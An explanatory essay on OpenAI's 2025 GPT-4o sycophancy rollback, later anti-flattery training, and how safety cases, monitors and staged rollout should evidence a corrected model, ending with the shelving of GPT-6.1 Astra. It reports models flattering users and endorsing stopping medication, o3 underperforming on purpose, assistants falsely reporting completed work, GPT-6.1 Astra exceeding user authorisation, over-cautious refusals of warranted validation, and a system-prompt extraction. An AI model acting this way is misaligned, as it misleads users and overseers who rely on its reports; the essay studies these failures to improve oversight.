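OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished on April 25. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he also admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people) and promised a fix.

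Users soon posted examples. In one described by VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT said a joke business selling excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. A screenshot mentioned in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) appeared to show it telling a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

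OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI published its first account on Tuesday night and a longer one on Friday, May 2.

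In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the change. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the wording is genuine, the old prompt may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, although OpenAI attributed it to training.

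### The mechanism OpenAI proposed

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

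An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training scores each possible answer by a weighted average of the main reward and user feedback. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 with users. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback carries a share w of the weight, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

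flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, or when user feedback carries more than about 29 percent of the weight. At 20 percent, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, which reverses what the model learns from this prompt.

Two changes can also be harmless separately and harmful together. If user feedback stays at 20 percent of the weight and a third reward, say for up-to-date information, takes 40 percent and scores both answers the same, the main reward is left with 40 percent. The honest answer's advantage on the main reward is then worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the flattering answer's advantage on user feedback is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the flattering answer wins. With the third reward but no user feedback, the main reward would have 60 percent of the weight, and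 the honest answer would win by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

OpenAI's posts don't report retraining the model with each change left out in turn, which would test this explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a simpler account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

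### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

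The safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mostly for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but a model can flatter people on any subject. OpenAI was extending its tests of hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches. On April 15, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company also removed "mass manipulation" from its framework for assessing risks before release, though tests for that risk might not have caught the flattery of individual users.

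OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, also brought people back to ChatGPT more often each day. But an A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had been trained partly to do well on that feedback, so a good result was weak evidence that the model had improved. In the example above, the flattering answer scores 0.9 with users and the honest one 0.4, so an A/B test would favor flattery, as training did.

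OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced employees talk to the model before launch, came closest to catching the problem. Some of them said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review, but they differ on how clear the warning was.

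OpenAI had good test results but unfavorable impressions from its expert testers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that expert testers should be able to veto a launch until someone persuades them to approve it. OpenAI gave testers part of that power by committing to block launches over behavior problems, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good.

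The flattery was also unusually crude, which helped users notice it. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, called GPT-4o "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more subtly could have passed the same checks and stayed in use longer.

### What the rollback left in place

On May 8, Steven Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether the rollback had solved the problem and what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Other evidence suggests that the rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left a good deal of it.

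ChatGPT became more measured after the rollback. When a reporter for CNN (2025) then asked it whether she was a god, it said that the idea could be explored as a metaphor but that no evidence supported it literally. This evidence comes from a single question asked once.

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because GG had improved the model's math, science and coding. Users had noticed the trend before HH. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes complaints that built up over about ten days and then rose steeply after the April update.

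This complicates OpenAI's explanation. If the update first introduced the thumbs-based reward, as the second post implies, that reward can't be why GG flattered people, and something earlier must have pushed GPT-4o in the same direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes one possible cause. OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. OpenAI's first post also leaves unclear when the thumbs-based reward began, because it describes learning from thumbs feedback as part of how the company normally shapes its models.

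Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, or which version was responsible. But some crises began before the April update and others occurred after the rollback, so OpenAI could not have prevented them all by withdrawing the update sooner.

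### Training GPT-5 against flattery

OpenAI kept the adjusted system prompt on the restored GPT-4o, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with GPT-5 on August 7, says system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training. In April, Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior, had called prompts too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

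For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore made sycophancy part of the reward. It collected conversations representative of real use, scored each of the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the scores in RL. In the invented example, with user feedback at 40 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.08, so deducting more than that from flattering answers would put the honest one ahead again. But the deduction works only on flattery that the grader recognizes. Adler told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic may teach it only to avoid being obvious about it.

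| Measurement by OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main model | GPT-5 thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in sycophantic answers in real use, free users | Baseline | −69% | Not given |
| Change in sycophantic answers in real use, paying users | Baseline | −75% | Not given |

The thinking model reasons at length before answering. The figures from real use are more informative than the score on fixed conversations because they come from a random sample of answers rather than prompts chosen to bring out flattery, but they are preliminary results from early A/B tests. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not with the withdrawn HH, so the drop was more than a recovery from the April update. The company doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the reward also scored the tests. If it did, the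 tests would also have missed any flattery that the grader missed in training.

Outside assessments partly supported this result. In October 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns across a long conversation. This weakness matters for sycophancy, which builds up as people talk. *FIGS* (2026) studied eight newer models in longer conversations and found that 94 percent of the failures it identified came after the first reply, so tests that score only that reply would miss most of them.

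### Complaints about a colder model

When OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, it tried to retire GPT-4o, which it had corrected by rollback. Some users said that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many complained that it had forgotten their earlier rapport. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, alongside GPT-5.

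According to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, Altman wrote on August 10 that a small percentage of users could not keep a clear line between reality and fiction. On August 15, OpenAI nevertheless made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures. Futurism noted that the announcement didn't explain how praising a user's question differs from flattery. On OpenAI's forum, a developer who was about to build GPT-5 into a product complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers.

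OpenAI remained under pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. On October 14, Altman announced an upcoming version that could have a personality more like what people had liked about GPT-4o.

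OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. The retirement didn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that outside developers could still use it through the company's API. In the notice, OpenAI also promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models, which suggests that some corrections had gone too far.

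### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

Independent measurements from 2026 are less encouraging than OpenAI's figures for GPT-5. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it. Since 2024, newer models had been slightly more sycophantic than older ones, though the difference could be due to chance. About 65 percent of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. That average doesn't show how much better GPT-5.2 was than GPT-4o, and the study measured one-sided support, which a model can give without effusive praise. Still, sycophancy evidently persisted after the large improvement OpenAI reported in August 2025.

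*FIGS* also tested a system prompt that told models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This is more than one would expect from OpenAI's remarks about prompts, although the prompts and models were different. But in 110 scenarios where the user deserved validation, the prompt raised the rate at which Sol wrongly withheld it from 0.9 to 25.5 percent, and the rate for Astra from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. About half of these new failures were severe.

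A low sycophancy score isn't enough to show that a model has improved. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that adopt a position because the user holds it also tend to adopt one that a reliable source endorses. A correction could lower the score by making a model less likely to change its position even when it should, as happened in some of Ma and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's published sycophancy results for GPT-5 don't include a test for this problem.

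### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI's two posts contain a long list of promised changes, and later releases bear out some more clearly than others.

| Promise | What later releases show |
|---|---|
| Make sycophancy tests part of the release process | GPT-5's system card reports them, but the October 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Luna gave no comparative results for flattery |
| Let behavior problems block a launch | The GPT-5 card reports sycophancy scores without naming one that would have stopped the release |
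| Sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" test before release | Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5, which is similar but not an open trial for ordinary users |
| Extend testing to other behavior problems | OpenAI created a test of emotional reliance for GPT-5's October 2025 update |
| Announce even subtle updates and their limitations | OpenAI announced the August 2025 change of tone, but without test figures |
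| Let users choose among personalities | ChatGPT now has preset styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm |

The figure for early-access partners comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The emotional-reliance test appears in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which also reports that the October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. The choice of personalities is the easiest promise to confirm, and it lets users ask for the warmth that OpenAI had been trying to moderate.

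In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Of its promises, this one is the closest to the cause and the hardest to check. The GPT-5 card's section on training data doesn't mention any such change. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that the company also didn't promise to stop using thumbs feedback as a reward. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, argued that no reward signal should come from users, because a model trained on one will learn to manipulate them. OpenAI's reason for keeping such signals is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

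Both positions are compatible with the invented example, where user feedback does no harm if it has less than 29 percent of the weight. But that threshold depends on how much users prefer flattery on a particular prompt, and it falls when a developer adds other rewards that dilute the main one. A weight that was safe in one update can therefore be too high in the next, so a developer that keeps user feedback in the reward has to test for sycophancy again whenever it changes the mix of rewards.

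## What a corrected model must show before it replaces the old one

A developer can't use test scores to decide whether to release a corrected model until it has worked out what they are evidence for. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders how safety cases should apply to the most advanced AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning as part of developing a system. On that definition, a developer that retrains a released model should be able to explain again why the result is safe enough.

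### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a company sells an assistant that books trips, moves files and sends invoices, then tells the user what it has done. The company wants to claim that the assistant doesn't deceive users. That claim is too vague to test, so the company settles on a narrower one about false reports and counts every false report, whatever its cause. The table sets out the case and a defeater, which is a finding that undermines it.

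| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary office work, fewer than one task in 1,000 ends with the assistant reporting something it did not do |
| Argument | If false reports were more common, realistic tests would have turned some up, and a monitor catches most of those that remain |
| Evidence | No false reports in 3,000 simulated tasks; the monitor flagged 95 of 100 false reports that testers had planted |
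| Defeater | When an outside service fails to respond in time, the assistant reports success in 40 cases out of 100 |

Without the defeater, the evidence fits the claim. An assistant that gave a false report in one task in 1,000, on average, would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without one.

But none of the 3,000 tasks included a timeout. If one office task in 100 does, the assistant gives a false report in at least 0.01 × 0.4 of all tasks, or four in 1,000, and the claim is false. About 30 of the simulated tasks should then have included a timeout, so they resembled office work less closely than the company had assumed. Other defeaters weaken an argument without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the assistant could tell simulated tasks from real ones, the 3,000 good results would be weaker evidence, though the assistant might still be honest.

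The company now trains the assistant on the 100 timeout tasks, paired with honest reports, and the new version gets all 100 right. This shows only that the model learned the tasks it was trained on. The result from the 3,000 simulated tasks came from the old weights. To apply it to the new version, the company has to assume that retraining did not change the model's behavior on those tasks, even though the retraining was meant to change how the model reports its work.

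A short correction may barely move most weights, and the old model's results often predict the new model's. But a small amount of training can still cause a large change, as when Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training in six steps.

Fresh timeout tasks can test the repair if the company has enough of them. If the model reports honestly on 30 out of 30, its failure rate on timeouts could still be nearly 10 percent. With one timeout per 100 tasks, that rate would produce almost one failure per 1,000 tasks, which is the most the claim allows for failures of all kinds. If the model reports honestly on 300 out of 300, its failure rate on timeouts is probably below 1 percent, which would produce less than a tenth of the allowed failures.

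### Which evidence survives retraining

Developers have to repeat behavioral tests on the new weights, even where they expect no change. They can reuse most of the questions. Prompts that exposed the fault and were then used in training can't confirm the correction, though a model that still fails them has clearly not been repaired. Held-out prompts also become less reliable each time a developer rejects a version based on them and tries again. If a correction that doesn't work has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A developer who expects to make several attempts needs a final set of prompts that it uses only once.

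Some safety cases depend on what a model can't do. A company might argue that its assistant couldn't alter the logs of its own actions even if it tried. A few hundred SFT examples about honest reporting are unlikely to teach that skill, so the old evidence largely still applies, with a spot check. Long RL on difficult tasks can extend a model's abilities, so the developer has to measure the limits again afterward. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI now applies tougher safeguards when it scales up post-training. The old limits may also have been set too low. OpenAI's o3 sometimes scored badly on purpose, and training that removed this habit would reveal abilities that earlier tests had missed.

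Monitoring evidence has to be collected again because a monitor's success depends on how the model behaves and what it writes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat than if it leaves this out. A new version can be better aligned but harder to monitor. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes that model as its most aligned to date, yet its reasoning is harder to monitor.

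A corrected model can make fewer false reports than the old one and still let more of them reach users undetected. Suppose the old model makes 100 false reports in 100,000 tasks and a monitor catches 95 percent of them, so five reach users. The new model makes only 40 in the same number of tasks, but it explains its reasoning less fully and the monitor catches only 80 percent, so eight reach users.

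The developer cannot rely on findings about the old model's internals until it has checked them on the new weights. A probe trained on the old model detects a particular pattern of activity. Retraining may shift that pattern, so that the probe misses a fault that remains. It may also leave the pattern in place while the behavior disappears, as happened with the memorized secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. The developer therefore has to test the probe on cases where the new model misreports, or train another one. If the developer used the probe's readings to train or choose the new version, those readings are no longer independent evidence.

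All the evidence about the old model's history also applies to the corrected model. If the two versions share a pretraining run, the audit of the pretraining data and the record of how the fault arose cover both. The developer only has to add an audit of the corrective data.

### What the new version should show

The company should first check that it has fixed the fault. On timeout tasks not used in training, false reports should fall below a limit the company set before seeing any results. The model should also meet this limit when tasks are interrupted for other reasons, such as a full disk or an expired password, and when prompts share features with the faulty training data, because any remaining false reports might appear only in response to those features.

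The correction also has to last through further training, because the company will keep updating the model. To test this, the company can train one copy on unrelated material and another on a small amount of the original bad data. False reports from the first copy should stay below the limit. The second copy should be compared with a clean model trained on the same bad examples, and it should not relapse much faster than the clean model develops the bad behavior.

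To look for regressions, the company needs a fixed set of tasks that the old version handled acceptably. It should choose them before the correction begins, keep them out of the training data, and decide how large a drop in performance it would accept. The set should include plenty of tasks in which nothing goes wrong, because an assistant that ended every report by warning that it might have failed would seem corrected but be useless.

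The company can check its explanation of how the fault arose against the old version's behavior. Suppose it finds that training rewarded reports that sounded complete and never included an interrupted task. The old version should then have misreported full disks and expired passwords as well as timeouts. If it reported those other failures honestly, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the company can't be sure it has corrected the right thing.

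OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and looked for causes. One cause was that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. When OpenAI trained the model to remember them, it found that the model stayed aligned for longer. This is the company's own report, and OpenAI added monitoring at the same time, but a diagnosis that predicts which training will help is much stronger evidence than a falling failure rate alone. In September 2026, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers investigating and disclosing such faults, so outsiders may see more of these accounts.

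The new version should then reach users in stages. OpenAI now moves a model from research in isolated environments to use by its own employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. If the company in the example handles a million tasks a day and gives the new version 1 percent of them, that version will encounter about 100 timeouts a day. The old version would have misreported about 40 of them, so a day or two is enough to see whether the repair works in real use. The company has to compare the assistant's reports with its server logs, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain.

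Finally, the company needs a tested way to return to the old version. It should move some traffic to that version, time the switch, and decide beforehand what result would trigger a return. The old version still has the original fault, so going back is only safe with temporary protection, such as a program that detects timeouts and corrects the report.

### The case for releasing a partial repair sooner

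Users have the faulty version until this testing ends, so a repair that removes most of a fault can be worth releasing even if the developer can't yet show that it meets every requirement.

In the example, the old assistant gives about 4,000 false reports a day. Suppose a first repair removes three-quarters of them, and the full set of tests would take 20 days. Releasing the repair at once would prevent 3,000 × 20 = 60,000 false reports. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the repair introduces a new fault, which would spoil 20,000 tasks a day for the five days the company would need to notice it and switch back. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20,000 × 5 = 10,000 spoiled tasks, so releasing early is much better. If the fault instead deleted users' files, and each deletion was ten times as bad as a false report, the expected harm would equal that of 100,000 false reports, and the company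 should wait.

The benefit also shrinks if the company has a good stopgap. If a new line in the system prompt would prevent half of the false reports, the old version would give 2,000 a day, and the partial repair would prevent only 1,000 of those. Over 20 days, early release would prevent 20,000 false reports, a third of the first figure.

Tests can also miss failures that appear in use. OpenAI says its experience with the long-running model reinforced the value of releasing models gradually and learning from use. The company built new tests from failures its employees had encountered, and improvement on those tests carried over to safer behavior in use. This supports early release to a small group more than skipping tests, since OpenAI withdrew the model when the failures appeared and restored only limited access after the repair.

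The strongest argument against early release is that a partial repair may fix only the failures people notice. Complaints would then fall faster than the harm, and the developer would feel less pressure to finish the repair. The developer can limit this risk by treating the partial repair as temporary and continuing to run the full set of tests.

Early release therefore makes sense when the fault is hurting people now, no stopgap or earlier version without the fault is available, and the developer could quickly detect and reverse any new damage. GPT-5's replies to people in mental distress met at least some of these conditions. The harm was serious, and going back to GPT-4o would not have helped, since outside reviewers found that model worse at detecting mental health problems. But a new fault in the same kind of conversation might have been hard to notice, which would have been a reason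 to keep the first release small.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company chose to withhold the model instead of training it further and releasing it on schedule, which it could have done. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to let behavior problems block a launch, and this is the clearest case of its doing so.

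Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells the Wall Street Journal's report, says the new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorized, sometimes by trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

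A good result on one version of a model guarantees little about the next. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that some of OpenAI's safety measures then got worse with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that relied on the earlier improvement would have missed the later decline.

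Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at obstacles. The new model gave up less often, an improvement OpenAI calls reducing "laziness". Further training against overreach could have brought the laziness back, and each attempt would have needed new tests of both. OpenAI also had little reason to hurry. No user had the new model yet, and GPT-6 Astra was already available and did better on the two measures that worried the company, so users missed only the new model's improvements while they waited. A developer whose faulty model is already in use has more reason to hurry, because users are exposed to its faults until it is replaced.

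Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, and Origo says the company may use the model's base for further training. Neither report specifies which weights OpenAI would start from. If it repeats post-training from a checkpoint that predates the regression, it discards whatever taught the model to overreach. If it continues from the shelved weights, the tendency to overreach could survive in a suppressed form, and the next model's safety case would have to treat both faults found in GPT-6.1 Astra as possible defeaters.

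The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI had run 10,000 agents at once on a new model after only a few days of training, and argues that nobody could have known by then whether the model was aligned. If developers can produce a successor in about a week, how quickly they can responsibly replace a model will depend on the time needed to gather evidence about the successor, not the time needed to train it.

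### What developers and rules now require

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any RL run on their most advanced models, and hopes this will eventually amount to a full safety case. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level and make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft.

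The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several of them would help with a correction:

- Developers should clean the training data and avoid rewarding models that cheat, which addresses the source of a fault as well as its symptoms.
- They should track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set a level that blocks further progress.
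- Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.
- Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterward, which preserves the evidence for any later account of the cause.

These guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal use or public release. They would not cover a correction made with SFT. OpenAI partly addressed these omissions in November 2026 by describing the reviews a model must pass before each stage, including release. It said it had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

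Most other company rules depend on a model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a policy under which Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks, all of which concern catastrophic risks. Because flattery is not a catastrophic risk, a company could follow such a framework and still release a poorly tested fix for it.

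The law comes closer to addressing updates directly. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer that signs must report why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable, and update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must update the report before the changed model reaches the market.

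OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how it meets the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. California's act requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether a hundred steps of corrective training count as a substantial modification. The question would hardly matter for many faults, because OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and an assistant that wrongly says it has sent an invoice fits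 none of these.
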